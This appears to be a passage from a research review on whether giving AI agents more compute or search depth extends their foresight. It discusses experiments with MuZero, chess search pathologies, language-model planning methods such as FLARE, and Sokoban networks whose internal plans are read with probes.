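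A deeper planner sometimes fails where a shallower one succeeds. The shortest path through six gems may differ from the shortest path through five, and it may end badly. An experimenter using this method should check that the deeper planners also solve each task. Otherwise, a higher dose could reduce the share of good choices even though the agent looks further ahead and has the same goals.

The researchers compared the first plans of 65 people with 500 runs of each planner on each puzzle. For every required depth from 1 to 8, the planner with exactly that depth most often fitted best, which suggests that people adapt their planning to the puzzle. The fit improved when the planners sometimes moved at random, but with these random moves included, the researchers could no longer tell from the data whether people adapt or always plan eight gems ahead and make mistakes. Everyone had the same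 time limit. Giving people different amounts of time before their first move would turn the task into a dose-response experiment and might help to show which explanation is right.

A task that needs more lookahead often needs a longer description, and longer text alone can make a language model less accurate. Verma kept a tracking task at six dependent steps and lengthened only the surrounding text. Qwen3-8B solved all 30 trials at about 2,000 tokens but only 9 of 30 at about 16,000. Descriptions should therefore be about equally long at every level of required lookahead.

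It also helps to check that tasks meant to be harder really are. In another of Verma's tests, a model found every item hidden in a text in 25 per cent of trials with four items and 85 per cent of trials with eight. When there were eight items, more of them were near the end of the text, where the model found them more easily. Verma discarded the result and fixed the positions.

### Hard to foresee or slow to pay

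In the earlier choice between 3 now and 10 after four steps, the required lookahead equals the payoff delay, so an agent that fails could be struggling with either. Experimenters can separate the two by independently varying the number of events between the choice and the reward and how long those events take. In each of these invented examples, the alternative is a smaller, immediate reward.

| | Pays within a minute | Pays after a year |
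|---|---|---|
| One event to work out | A button releases 10 | A deposit grows to 10 |
| Eight linked events to work out | A chain of eight switches releases 10 | A project pays 10 after eight stages |

An agent with limited foresight makes mistakes on the switches and the project at low doses and improves on both at higher doses. An agent with a short-horizon preference turns down the deposit at every dose, although it can easily foresee the payment. It should still get better at the switches as the dose rises. A later section examines choices between dated rewards, which resemble the deposit.

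### Controls

The experimenter runs each task in two versions at every dose. One version states the later consequences of each option, so the agent doesn't need foresight to know them, and the other leaves them out. A patient agent should choose the long-run option in the stated version even at the lowest dose. The gap between the versions shows how much of an agent's short-sighted behaviour comes from limited foresight. The statement should describe both options at similar length, because mentioning only the later reward could steer the agent towards it.

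Filler tokens, such as a row of dots, add length without adding any written reasoning. If dots shift the agent's choices as much as reasoning does, the content of the reasoning did not cause the shift. Early work by Lanham and colleagues found that filler did not help commercial models, which would have made it an ideal placebo, but more recent models can benefit from it. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) found in *Reading Between the Dots* that DeepSeek V3 solved 31 per cent of small systems of equations without filler and 61 per cent with it. They also copied the model's stored internal states at the dots from one problem into another. The first problem's answer then rose from about 236th to 15th in the model's ranking of possible answers to the second, so the model had been working on the first problem while it processed the dots.

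Dots placed after the question are therefore a small dose of compute. Filler placed before the question gave no benefit on the tasks that Brauer and colleagues tried, so it makes a better placebo. Models differ in how much they gain from filler, so experimenters should first test it on their own agent. Qwen 3 480B, for example, gained slightly on one task and not at all on addition.

With an instructed horizon, the prompt tells the agent how many steps ahead to consider, such as two or eight, while the dose of compute stays the same. If the longer instruction leads the agent to make long-run choices, the agent could already look that far ahead but wasn't doing so unprompted. However, the instruction may also suggest which answer the experimenter wants.

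Nunes and colleagues show how strongly such hints can affect a model's answers. They told each model in some runs that it had 4 seconds to answer and in others that it must reflect for 15 seconds. Both versions required a single-token answer, so the amount of computation hardly differed. When someone had broken only the letter of a rule, an older model, Gemini Pro 1.5, judged the rule broken in 54 per cent of cases when given 4 seconds and 70 per cent when told to reflect for 15. The time instructions had no effect on GPT-4o and Llama 3.2, but all four newer models in a second experiment responded to them in some way. In a third experiment, they removed all mention of time and varied only the effort setting, and three of the five models showed no significant change. It is therefore safer to change the dose without mentioning it in the prompt.

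Running each task several times per setting helps to separate a real shift in choice from a change in noise. Sun and colleagues ran agents on each task once per effort setting. When effort was raised from high to xhigh, GPT-5.6-sol solved five command-line tasks that it had failed at high and failed eight that it had solved. In a check on different tasks, with four runs per setting, such reversals occurred about as often as chance would produce them.

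With many runs, an experimenter can estimate the probability of each choice. In a common model, the agent compares the value of the long-run option, *V*<sub>L</sub>, with that of the nearer one, *V*<sub>N</sub>, and then chooses with some randomness:

$$P(\text{long-run option}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (V_L - V_N)}}$$

A larger β means less randomness. If the agent values the nearer option more, this probability stays below one half for every β, and heavy noise brings it close to one half. A rise from 10 to 40 per cent could therefore come from added randomness alone, which is a real risk with forced continuation, but a rise to 90 per cent means that the agent now values the options differently. One hundred runs give a standard error of at most 5 percentage points, which is enough to tell these cases apart.

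### Estimating depth from choices

The share of long-run choices shows when an agent switches, but not how far ahead it looked. To estimate depth, researchers can fit a model of a limited planner to the agent's choices. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) presents a general method. "Latent" means that researchers have to infer the budget because they cannot observe it.

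The method has four steps:

1. Choose a search procedure that can stop at any point and still pick an action.
2. For each possible budget *b*, calculate how likely the procedure is to pick each action *a* in situation *s*, given rewards *R*.
3. Give each agent *i* its own probabilities *p<sub>i</sub>*(*b*) of using each budget, and average over the budgets:

$$P_i(a \mid s) = \sum_b p_i(b)\, \pi(a \mid s; R, b)$$

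4. Find the rewards and the budget probabilities that make the observed choices most likely.

The calculation is practical because a search to depth 20 passes through depths 1 to 19, so one run gives the predictions for every depth.

Jacob and colleagues first tried the method on five simulated agents whose budgets they knew. The agents walked through a maze with five exits, each worth a different reward. Each agent searched a fixed number of moves ahead (1, 2, 5, 10 or 20) and scored the positions at the edge of its search by the distance and reward of each exit. The method recovered the five budgets almost perfectly and predicted 44 per cent of the agents' next moves. A model in which agents know the best routes but act with random noise predicted 20 per cent, and its noise estimates did not differ significantly between the five agents.

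The noise model fails because it accounts only for how good an option is, not for how hard it is to find. Jacob and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that prefers an orange star to a blue one. It walks to the orange star in an easy maze but settles for the blue star in a maze where the orange one is harder to find, even though the best route isn't any longer. The noise model predicts the same choice in both mazes. A model with a limited search budget can explain the different choices without a change in the agent's preferences.

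The maze is a favourable test because the fitted model has the same form as the simulated agents. Even so, more than half of the predictions were wrong, which Jacob and colleagues suggest was due to errors in the estimated rewards. An experiment on foresight needs good estimates of both the budget and the rewards, and the experimenter can make the rewards easier to estimate by setting them in advance.

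Chess allows a test with real people, and we can assume they all want to win. Jacob and colleagues modelled players as running a Monte Carlo tree search and estimated the number of simulations from their moves. The estimate rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed for the game. The increase with time is close to a dose-response curve, although it did not come from a controlled experiment on the same players. The model predicted moves only slightly better than the alternatives, getting about 44.2 per cent right, compared with 43.6 to 43.8 per cent for a version that varied how far players departed from their first instinct and 42.1 per cent for a model with no search.

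A related method infers a limited planner's goal. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Tan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models an agent that explores a limited number of positions, carries out the best partial plan it has found, and then plans again. In one example, an agent uses its only key to get closer to a blue gem and can then go no further, but the method still infers that the agent wanted the blue gem.

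In earlier models, short-sighted agents gave no weight to rewards beyond a fixed horizon, so they had no reason to pick up a key if the gem lay outside that horizon. Tan and colleagues describe agents that estimate their distance from the goal, so they can make progress towards a gem without having planned the whole route.

Tan and colleagues also tested the method when the assumed planner was wrong. In the world of keys and gems, the method identified the correct goal in 73 per cent of cases by three quarters of the way through each path when the assumed planner matched the simulated agents. Accuracy fell to 53 per cent when the agents stopped searching much sooner than assumed.

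Neither method estimates patience. For a foresight experiment, researchers would need to add a discount factor to the model and hold it constant across doses. They would also need to check the result on simulated agents with every combination of short or long lookahead and low or high patience. The check will fail if the lookahead each task requires always equals its payoff delay, because a short search and a steep discount then lead to many of the same choices.

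### An invented experiment

The following experiment and all its numbers are invented. An agent can take a reward of 6 now or wait eight rounds for a reward of 10. The experimenter varies how many events the agent must trace to discover the larger reward. The easiest tasks have one event that takes eight rounds, and the hardest have eight events that take one round each, so the delay is always the same. The dose is the agent's budget of reasoning tokens, set at 250, 1,000, 4,000 or 16,000. The agent faces 100 versions of each task at each dose.

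The table gives the expected percentage of long-run choices. Cells with four numbers give one for each dose, from lowest to highest. The last column is the control in which the agent is told the later outcome in the task. In the last two rows, the agent can trace all eight events even at the lowest dose.

| Hypothesis | 1 event | 2 events | 4 events | 8 events | Outcome stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
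| Limited foresight, patient agent | 80, 98, 100, 100 | 20, 80, 98, 100 | 2, 20, 80, 98 | 0, 2, 20, 80 | 100 at every dose |
| Short-horizon preference | 0 at every dose | 0 at every dose | 0 at every dose | 0 at every dose | 0 at every dose |
| Patient agent, but compute does not extend lookahead | 80 at every dose | 20 at every dose | 2 at every dose | 0 at every dose | 100 at every dose |
| Compute makes the agent more patient | 10, 35, 75, 95 | 10, 35, 75, 95 | 10, 35, 75, 95 | 10, 35, 75, 95 | 10, 35, 75, 95 |
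| Compute only reduces noise in a patient agent's choices | 60, 75, 90, 98 | 60, 75, 90, 98 | 60, 75, 90, 98 | 60, 75, 90, 98 | 60, 75, 90, 98 |

A convenient summary of each curve is the dose at which half the choices become long-run. If the share is *p*<sub>1</sub> at dose *d*<sub>1</sub>, just below one half, and *p*<sub>2</sub> at the next dose *d*<sub>2</sub>, just above it, the half-way dose is approximately

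$$d_{50} = d_1 \left(\frac{d_2}{d_1}\right)^{(0.5 - p_1)/(p_2 - p_1)} .$$

For the agent with limited foresight and four events, the share rises from 20 per cent at 1,000 tokens to 80 per cent at 4,000, so the half-way dose is 2,000 tokens. It is 500 tokens for two events and 8,000 for eight, so it quadruples each time the number of events doubles. For one event, the experiment shows only that the half-way dose is below 250 tokens. If compute instead makes the agent more patient, the half-way dose is about 1,700 tokens regardless of the number of events.

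An agent that switches to the long-run option may still discount future rewards. It prefers 10 after eight rounds to 6 now if its discount factor is above about 0.94 per round. If it still waited when the nearer reward was raised to 9, its discount factor would have to be above about 0.987.

The experimenter also has to check how much of the offered dose the agent uses. Suppose the agent with limited foresight never uses more than 3,000 tokens, however many it is offered. Its share of long-run choices on the eight-event tasks would then level off at about 12 per cent. It would seem to be refusing the later reward, although it had never reasoned for long enough to discover it.

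## What happens when the experimenter sets the search depth directly?

Search depth is a poor measure of how far ahead an agent with an explicit search effectively sees, because its leaf evaluation may already reflect much of what would happen beyond that depth. This complicates the compute test for the agents that should be easiest to test, since the experimenter sets their depth directly.

### How a two-step search can serve a long horizon

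With a discount factor γ and a leaf evaluation, a search to depth *k* gives an action the value

$$\hat{Q}_k(a) = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \dots + \gamma^k r_k + \gamma^{k+1}\, \hat{V}(s_{k+1}) ,$$

where *s*<sub>*k*+1</sub> is the position at the edge of the search and V̂ estimates all the rewards after it. If V̂ is exactly right, this sum is the true long-run value at every depth, and a search with *k* = 0 picks the same action as one with *k* = 50. If V̂ can be wrong by up to ε, the chosen action falls short of the best one by at most 2γ<sup>*k*+1</sup>ε. At γ = 0.99, ten extra steps of search shrink that bound by only about 10 per cent. Halving the error of the leaf evaluation halves it.

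In the choice between 3 now and 10 after four steps, the patient agent with a two-step search took the 3 because it had no leaf evaluation. If a leaf evaluation scored the position two steps along the waiting path above 3, the same agent would wait, with no change in its search depth or patience. A network trained on many episodes can provide such a score because it learns which positions tend to lead to a 10.

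The leaf evaluation can also contain a time preference. DeepMind's MuZero, which learns its own model of the game it plays, trains its value network to predict a discounted sum of future rewards. Searching deeper with that network doesn't give later rewards more weight, because the leaf scores are already discounted. To isolate the effect of depth, an experimenter could run the search twice at each depth, once with the learned leaf evaluation and once with every leaf set to zero. The difference would show how much of the agent's apparent foresight comes from the network.

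### MuZero with more and less search

Before each move, MuZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search inside its learned model. A policy network suggests which actions to try, and a value network scores the leaves of the search tree. *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) studied MuZero on eight tasks, including the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Go on a small board, Atari games and simulated robot control.

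One experiment capped the search tree at a depth of 1, 2, 3 or 5 steps or left it unlimited, with the number of simulations held constant. The cap made little difference on most tasks, and even in Sokoban and Go, agents with a two-step tree did reasonably well. Deeper trees helped overall in Sokoban, Go, Ms. Pacman and a swinging task called Acrobot, but hurt performance in Minipacman, a simplified Ms. Pacman.

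The cap on search depth applied during training, and the agents then played without any search, so these results do not form a dose-response curve. Each depth produced a different network with its own learned values. The comparison shows how much search an agent needs to learn from, not how far a trained agent looks ahead.

In a further experiment, which comes closer to the compute test, Hamrick and colleagues gave trained agents up to 625 simulations per move, though most had trained with 50 or fewer. At its usual budget, MuZero scored 7.4 percentage points higher than it did with no search. At 625 simulations, the median score was 4.7 points lower than at the usual budget. Acrobot and Sokoban improved slightly with more simulations, Minipacman got worse, and the other tasks showed no overall trend. The experiment left out Go, where MuZero's developers had earlier found that more search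 helps.

Most of the benefit of search came during training. In a separate comparison, agents that searched throughout training but not in the test reached a median of 90.3 per cent of full MuZero's score, compared with 46.7 per cent for agents that only ever used one step of lookahead. The networks had learned from the results of earlier searches, so turning search off at test time does not remove the agent's foresight. A flat curve from such an agent is therefore weak evidence of a short-horizon preference.

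The most dramatic result came from switching to breadth-first search, which tries every action at each level, however unpromising. Here it picked the action with the highest estimated value. Any amount of this search made scores collapse, even when an exact simulator replaced the learned model and left the value network as the only learned part in use. In Sokoban, five simulations, enough to try each of the five actions once, did much worse than following the policy network alone. Hamrick and colleagues explain that the value network makes larger errors on actions the agent seldom takes. A search that tries every action and picks the highest estimate will therefore often pick the one that is most overestimated.

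In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) found a similar weakness in the learned model. They trained 20 to 30 agents on each of three tasks and compared the model's predicted rewards with the real ones. The predictions got worse as the behaviour being evaluated differed more from the behaviour that produced the training data. This limits how far planning can improve on what the agent already does. The policy network partly compensates by steering the search towards actions that the model predicts well. He and colleagues also cite Danihelka and colleagues, whose improved version of the search played strong Go with as few as two or four simulations per move.

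The same steering can hide an unfamiliar long-run option. At each point in the tree, MuZero tries the action with the highest value of

$$Q(a) + c\,\pi(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + N(a)} ,$$

where *Q*(*a*) is the current estimate for the action, π(*a*) is the probability that the policy network gives it, *N* is the number of simulations so far, *N*(*a*) is the number that tried this action, and *c* starts at 1.25 and grows slowly. Suppose a familiar action has an estimate of 0.5 and an untried one starts at 0. If the network gives the untried action a probability of 10 per cent, the search first tries it after about 30 simulations. At 1 per cent, it does so only after about 1,600, far more than the 625 in the experiment. Until then, the agent would seem indifferent to whatever the untried action leads to.

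### How a deeper search can make a worse choice

Chess programmers have known since the 1970s that a fixed depth limit can cause a program to throw material away, which they call the horizon effect. Suppose a program scores positions by counting pieces, and it is certain to lose a bishop, worth 3 points, on the fourth half-move from now (a half-move is a move by one side). It can delay that loss by two half-moves if it sacrifices a pawn, worth 1 point, which forces a reply.

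| Search depth in half-moves | Score of a quiet move | Score of the pawn sacrifice | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | −1 | Quiet move |
| 4 or 5 | −3 | −1 | Pawn sacrifice |
| 6 | −3 | −4 | Quiet move |

The program chooses the correct quiet move at depth 3 because its search does not reach the threat. It chooses a different move at depth 4 and returns to the quiet move at depth 6. A researcher who tested only depths 3 and 4 would conclude that deeper search made the program more short-sighted. Programs can avoid many such mistakes by searching further in unsettled positions, as Samuel's did when captures were pending.

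A deeper search can also do worse when there is no threat at the edge, an effect called game-tree pathology. Nau explained in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games* that theoretical work had identified an infinite class of game trees in which searching deeper does not improve decisions, although researchers had almost universally believed that it did. The effect comes from the way a search combines its errors. Suppose all ten available moves lose, and the program independently mistakes each resulting position for a win 10 per cent of the time. Because it keeps the best score, it will rate at least one move as winning 65 per cent of the time. With only two moves, the figure is 19 per cent. A deeper search repeats this selection at more levels, so errors can build up unless positions further down are easier to judge.

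In most real games, neighbouring positions have similar values, so evaluation errors have fewer independent chances to mislead a program's search. *When is it better not to look ahead?* (Nau, Luštrek and colleagues, 2010) found that the harm from looking ahead was greatest in games with many possible moves per turn, little similarity between neighbouring positions, and an evaluation that can take only a few distinct values. Looking ahead was still counterproductive in some situations in chess endgames, a modified version of the board game kalah and a sliding-tile puzzle.

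Pathology also occurs in single-agent tasks. *Thinking Too Much* describes it as a practical problem in pathfinding and cites conflicting evidence on how to prevent it. In one study, estimates that never overstate the remaining distance prevented it, but in another, on the sliding-tile puzzle, pessimistic estimates, which overstate that distance, did.

Monte Carlo tree search has a version of this problem too, because it averages the results below a move, whereas classical search takes the best or worst. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, study artificial games in which a single wrong move can turn a win into a loss. For example, if every turn offers two moves and exactly one keeps a won position won, then all the positions reached after the right move and one reply are wins for the player, compared with half of those reached after the wrong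 move and one reply. Two half-moves later, the shares are 75 and 62.5 per cent, and after another four they are 67.2 and 66.4 per cent. If the search spreads evenly over the tree, its averages for the two moves become almost identical as it deepens.

Nguyen and Ramanujan prove that in the most unforgiving of these games, more search leads to worse decisions even with a perfect leaf evaluation. But for a search of *N* positions, the proof requires the constant that controls how evenly the search spreads to be at least √(*N*<sup>3</sup>/(2 log *N*)). That is about 330 when *N* is 100, while practical searches often use a value near 1. Nguyen and Ramanujan's simulations suggest that the problem occurs in a range of such games, but the theorem alone gives little reason to expect it from an ordinary search.

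Agents that learn their own model face compounding error as well. A model that predicts each step correctly 95 per cent of the time gets a ten-step sequence right only about 60 per cent of the time. Hamrick and colleagues saw signs of this when they tested Minipacman agents on new mazes. Scores began to fall at around 125 simulations with the learned model, but only at 3,125 with an exact simulator. Because scores eventually fell even with the exact simulator, errors in the value and policy networks must also have played a part.

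### The same search with a different discount

Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, ran the complementary experiment, keeping the search settings fixed and varying the discount. Their experiment produced the procrastinating hyperbolic agent described earlier. The agent knows its world exactly. At every step it can take a reward of 4 or work towards a reward of 1,000, which requires six working steps in a row. With exponential and hyperbolic discounting, it searched ten steps ahead with 10,000 simulations.

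Lamont and colleagues raised the discount factor from 0.1 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1. At 0.4 and below, the agent always took the reward of 4 and earned 792 over 200 steps. At 0.6 and above, it always worked for the reward of 1,000 and earned 33,000. At 0.5, it behaved erratically and sometimes switched between the two. Changing the agent's patience alone was enough to move it from one extreme to the other. An agent needs a search horizon of at least seven steps to notice the reward of 1,000 in this world. A perfectly patient agent with a horizon of five could therefore have earned the same small rewards as an impatient agent with a horizon of ten.

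The erratic behaviour at 0.5 is harder to attribute to preference. Discounted at that rate, the large reward is worth about 31 at the start of the six steps, while taking the 4 at every step is worth about 8, so an exact planner would have worked for the 1,000. Lamont and colleagues suggest that the tree search struggled to find the better decision, and the size of the gap supports this explanation. An exact planner would also have waited at 0.4, where the large reward is worth about 10 and the small ones about 7, although moving the large reward one step later would reverse this. Some of the apparent impatience may therefore have come from noise in the search, even though the experiment was designed to vary only the discount.

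They also tested an agent that weights a reward at time *t* by *t*<sup>−1.01</sup>, measured from the start of the run, so that it becomes more patient as the run goes on. The agent searched seven steps ahead with 100,000 simulations throughout, but it took the reward of 4 for about 100 steps, then alternated, and finally settled on the reward of 1,000. If an experimenter had raised the dose over the same period, the result would have looked like a clear case of limited foresight. Experimenters should therefore test doses in random order, or restart the agent for each one.

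### Language models that choose one step at a time

Wang and colleagues argue that language models fail at long tasks because they reason greedily, taking the action that looks best locally at each step. Their formal argument uses two actions. One has the higher immediate score but leads to no reward, while the other leads to a reward of *M* one step later. A greedy agent earns nothing, however large *M* is, and an agent that looks one step further earns *M*. The argument assumes that reasoning is a series of local scores, but a model can also write about later steps before it chooses.

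Looking further helps only up to the edge of the window. In an episode of *H* steps where no single reward exceeds *R*<sub>max</sub>, Wang and colleagues prove that an agent with a window of *k* steps can fall short of the best possible total by at least

$$R_{\max} \left\lfloor \frac{H-1}{k+1} \right\rfloor .$$

The brackets mean rounding down. The bound comes from the worlds described earlier and holds only if the agent counts everything outside the window as zero. A leaf evaluation that scored the rewarding path even slightly higher would break the ties and remove the loss.

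The experiments used questions that a model answers by moving through a graph of facts, for example from a person to a birthplace to a country. Each question came with a part of the graph that contained a path to the answer. The experiments compared greedy choice, beam search with eight partial paths, a two-step lookahead, and the paper's own method, FLARE. FLARE is a Monte Carlo tree search that runs 16 simulations to a depth of three. The language model proposes up to eight actions at each position and scores whole simulated paths against each other, and the search passes those scores back to the earlier actions. The agent then takes one step and plans again.

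Wang and colleagues also built traps, which are opening moves that score high immediately but lead away from the answer or make it unreachable. The table gives averages over three sets of questions.

| Method | Fell into a trap at the first step | Reached the answer after a first error |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy choice | 55.6% | 5.4% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 11.4% |
| Two-step lookahead | 23.6% | 22.4% |
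| FLARE | 17.8% | 29.7% |

The comparison between greedy choice and lookahead gives the cleanest evidence here, because both use the same scores and differ only in how many steps they add up. Lookahead cut falls into traps by more than half. FLARE changes the evaluation as well as the search, so its further gain can't be attributed to depth. When the experimenters forced the right first move, all the strategies performed equally well, and when they forced the trap, all of them failed. The first choice therefore accounted for most of the difference between strategies. These results don't test impatience, because the traps only looked good and gave the agent no early reward to prefer.

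FLARE raised average accuracy on the hardest set of questions from 59.8 per cent under greedy choice to 71.8 per cent, using Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o models from 2024. Its accuracy kept rising as the token budget grew, while greedy choice gained almost nothing and the other two methods soon levelled off. Much of FLARE's efficiency came from limiting the number of proposed actions. Without that limit, the search needed about 61,000 tokens to reach the accuracy that full FLARE reached with 21,000.

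Training can achieve a similar effect without a search at test time. In a simulated household where agents complete chores through text commands, an agent with FLARE succeeded on 77.8 per cent of tasks, while one that was trained by reinforcement learning and reasoned before acting succeeded on 77.4 per cent. As with MuZero, an agent that does not search explicitly may still look ahead.

### When the search runs on a wrong map

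A deeper search cannot reveal a consequence that the agent's model of the world leaves out. In *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents*, Holt, Pouplin and colleagues (2026) tested language models on TextFrozenLake, a text game in which the player crosses a small grid to a goal and loses if they step into a hidden hole. One of the methods, Tree-of-Thought, has the model propose, extend and score branches of possible moves.

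At a search depth of one, Tree-of-Thought used about 515 tokens per action and got a normalised return of −52. At depth three it used 3,573 tokens and got −62, and at depth five it used 4,945 and got −51. Going from depth one to depth five used almost ten times as many tokens but barely changed the return, and an agent that moved at random did better, with −32. Another search method used over 20,000 tokens per action at depth three, and its return was also negative.

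Holt and colleagues' own agent writes down short facts after each attempt, such as the location of a hole, and uses them when it simulates later moves. With these facts and a search depth of two, it earned 8 using about 4,000 tokens per action. An agent with the facts but no search earned 2.3 using about 1,160 tokens. The facts clearly helped, but the extra benefit of searching is uncertain because the confidence intervals of the two results overlap widely.

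Once the agent had the facts, it avoided the holes, so its falls in the Tree-of-Thought runs came from missing information rather than indifference to falling. Supplying the facts works much like the control in which the experimenter states the outcome. Even with the facts, depth had no consistent effect across tasks. In a crafting game, average returns fell from 294 at depth one to 218 at depth two and 119 at depth three, though with so few runs the differences could be due to chance.

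### When the leaf evaluation is good

Board games show what search adds when a language model can accurately predict the result of each move and is good at evaluating the positions where the search stops. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.7-billion-parameter model on the text of game positions. It learned to list the legal moves, predict the position after each one, and estimate the chance of winning. The estimates it was trained to match came from specialised game engines, so its evaluation of a single move already reflected a long look ahead.

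In external search, a separate program runs a Monte Carlo tree search and uses the model to evaluate each position. The table gives playing strength in Elo points, a scale on which a player rated 200 points above an opponent scores about 76 per cent against them. Zero is the strength of a basic tree search that runs 100 simulations and evaluates positions by playing random moves. Ratings are comparable only within the same game.

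| Simulations per move | Chess | Connect Four | Hex |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1367 | 98 | 713 |
| 100 | 1435 | 342 | 884 |
| 250 | 1542 | 428 | 1002 |
| 500 | 1592 | 445 | 1048 |
| 1,000 | 1633 | 499 | not tested |
| 2,000 | 1707 | not tested | not tested |

In chess, the model without any search was 1,367 points stronger than the basic search, and 2,000 simulations added only another 340. In Connect Four, the model alone was only 98 points stronger, and search added about 400. Part of the first gain from adding search in Connect Four and Hex comes from a better way of reading the model's estimates, which Schultz and colleagues used only with search. The same change added 50 points in chess. The gain from a given amount of search therefore depends heavily on how much of the future the evaluation already covers. Extra simulations also average more evaluations, so these gains don't come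 from depth alone.

When many moves win with near certainty, a model that scores only the chance of winning may not favor the faster wins. It may then keep moving without finishing the game, as Samuel's program would have done with two kings against one. Schultz and colleagues addressed this by also training the model to output the engine's preferred move.

For internal search, the model was trained to write out the search tree in a single response. The prompt sets the depth and the number of moves to consider at each position. In one chess position, the model initially favoured a move that did not win. It then wrote out the consequences of its three best candidates one step further and found the only winning move. Playing strength rose with the size of the tree, but the tests only went up to a depth of two, with at most four moves per position.

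With internal search, the depth is visible in the model's text, so the experimenter doesn't have to infer it from a token count, as with an effort setting. The model produced a tree of the requested shape in 99.6 per cent of 5,980 positions. An experimenter could therefore ask for a depth, confirm that the model searched to it, and compare the resulting choices.

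## Do extra thinking steps remove short-sighted moves in a trained network?

Extra thinking steps remove some short-sighted moves in networks trained to play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and researchers have traced part of the change inside the network. These networks contain no search program whose depth can be set, so experimenters can only let them compute for longer before the first move.

### Why a greedy push can ruin a level

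In Sokoban, an agent walks around a small grid with walls and pushes four boxes onto four targets. It cannot pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and a box in a narrow passage may block off everything behind it. One bad push can make a level unsolvable long before the agent runs out of moves.

The rewards make such pushes tempting. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) gave their agents 1 for pushing a box onto a target and 10 for completing the level, and subtracted 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.01 for each step. Two later studies kept these rewards, though one raised the step penalty to 0.1, and both discounted future rewards by a factor of 0.97 per step during training. At that rate, a reward of 10 that arrives within 75 steps is worth more than an immediate reward of 1. An agent that takes a quick point and loses the level has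 therefore usually made a mistake by the standard of its training.

### A network that can wait before it moves

Guez and colleagues trained their network by model-free reinforcement learning, so it learned from rewards by trial and error, without an explicit model of the game's rules or a procedure for looking ahead. The network keeps a set of numbers for each square of the board and carries this internal state from one move to the next. It runs through its three layers three times per move. Each layer updates a square mainly from the squares around it, so a planned route grows across the board a little at a time.

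In a thinking step, the agent sees the same board again and cannot act, but the network still makes its three passes and updates its internal state. The dose is the number of thinking steps before the agent's first move. The network's weights are the same at every dose.

In 2019, Guez and colleagues gave five trained networks up to ten thinking steps on 5,000 levels that were harder than most of their training levels. Performance improved by about 5 per cent. A simpler recurrent network without their grid-shaped internal state did not improve, so extra steps help only if the network has learned a computation that benefits from repetition. The experiment did not show which mistakes the extra steps removed.

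### Waiting to place the first box

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a new copy of the network and looked for the source of the gain. Six thinking steps raised its success rate by 4.7 per cent, and the rate dropped slightly beyond 16 steps.

They then looked at the levels that the agent solved with six thinking steps but not with none. On these levels, the agent without thinking steps pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early. With six thinking steps, it gave up that early point and completed the level, as we would expect if the extra steps help an agent with limited foresight see further. Levels that took more thinking steps to solve also tended to have longer optimal solutions.

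The researchers selected these levels by their outcome, so the four-step gap describes cases where thinking helped, not a typical level. Thinking sometimes hurt performance. The agent solved one level with up to 16 thinking steps but failed it with 32 or more, and it took a less efficient route on another level after thinking. The 4.7 per cent gain is net of such losses.

### Pacing to gain time

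The agent sometimes gains thinking time without the experimenter's help by walking in a small loop that touches no box and ends where it started. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1, so the loop seems wasteful. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 of these cycles on medium-difficulty levels, and most started within the first five steps.

Several tests suggest that most cycles serve to give the network more computation. Six forced thinking steps removed about 75 per cent of the early cycles. When the researchers replaced a cycle with the same number of thinking steps, the agent followed its original route for at least 30 further steps in at least 60 per cent of levels. They also trained versions of the network that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller this penalty was, the more often the agent stood still instead of walking in a loop, while the total number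 of steps spent in cycles stayed roughly constant. Some cycles are probably accidental, since about a quarter of the early ones remained after the forced thinking steps.

Pacing is also evidence that the agent gives weight to later rewards, since an agent that gave them none would gain nothing by taking a 0.1 penalty per step to delay its first push. An agent with no forced thinking steps may still give itself several by pacing, so a comparison with that condition probably understates how much the extra computation helps.

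### The corridor

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained another network of the same design and built levels that each contain one tempting, short-sighted move. Each level has a corridor with one entrance and a box and a target at the far end. Another target is on the entrance square, with a second box right beside it, and the agent starts next to that box.

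One push puts the near box on the entrance target and earns a point at once. It also blocks the corridor, so the agent can never reach the far box. To solve the level, the agent first has to push the near box clear of the entrance.

Bush and colleagues made corridors of four lengths, with 80 levels of each, and gave the agent between zero and five thinking steps.

| Corridor length in squares | Thinking steps needed to solve at least half the levels |
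|---|---|
| 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 |
| 14 | 3 |

Bush and colleagues give the second length as 4 in their results but as 6 in their description of the levels. The 4 is almost certainly a mistake, since 6 also fits the even spacing of the other lengths.

Every four extra squares of corridor required about one more thinking step. If thinking had simply made the agent avoid the entrance target, the same number of steps should have worked at every length. Even with no thinking steps, the agent turned down the immediate point in at least half of the levels with the shortest corridor, so it was already choosing to wait when the consequence was close.

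### Reading the plan inside the network

Bush and colleagues tracked what changed during the thinking steps using probes, which are simple classifiers that predict something from a network's internal numbers. One probe used the 32 numbers that a layer holds for a square to predict whether the agent would step onto that square again, and from which direction. Another predicted which way the agent would next push a box off the square. Together, the predictions for all the squares map the agent's planned route. Probes given only the board did far worse, so the network must have computed much of this information itself.

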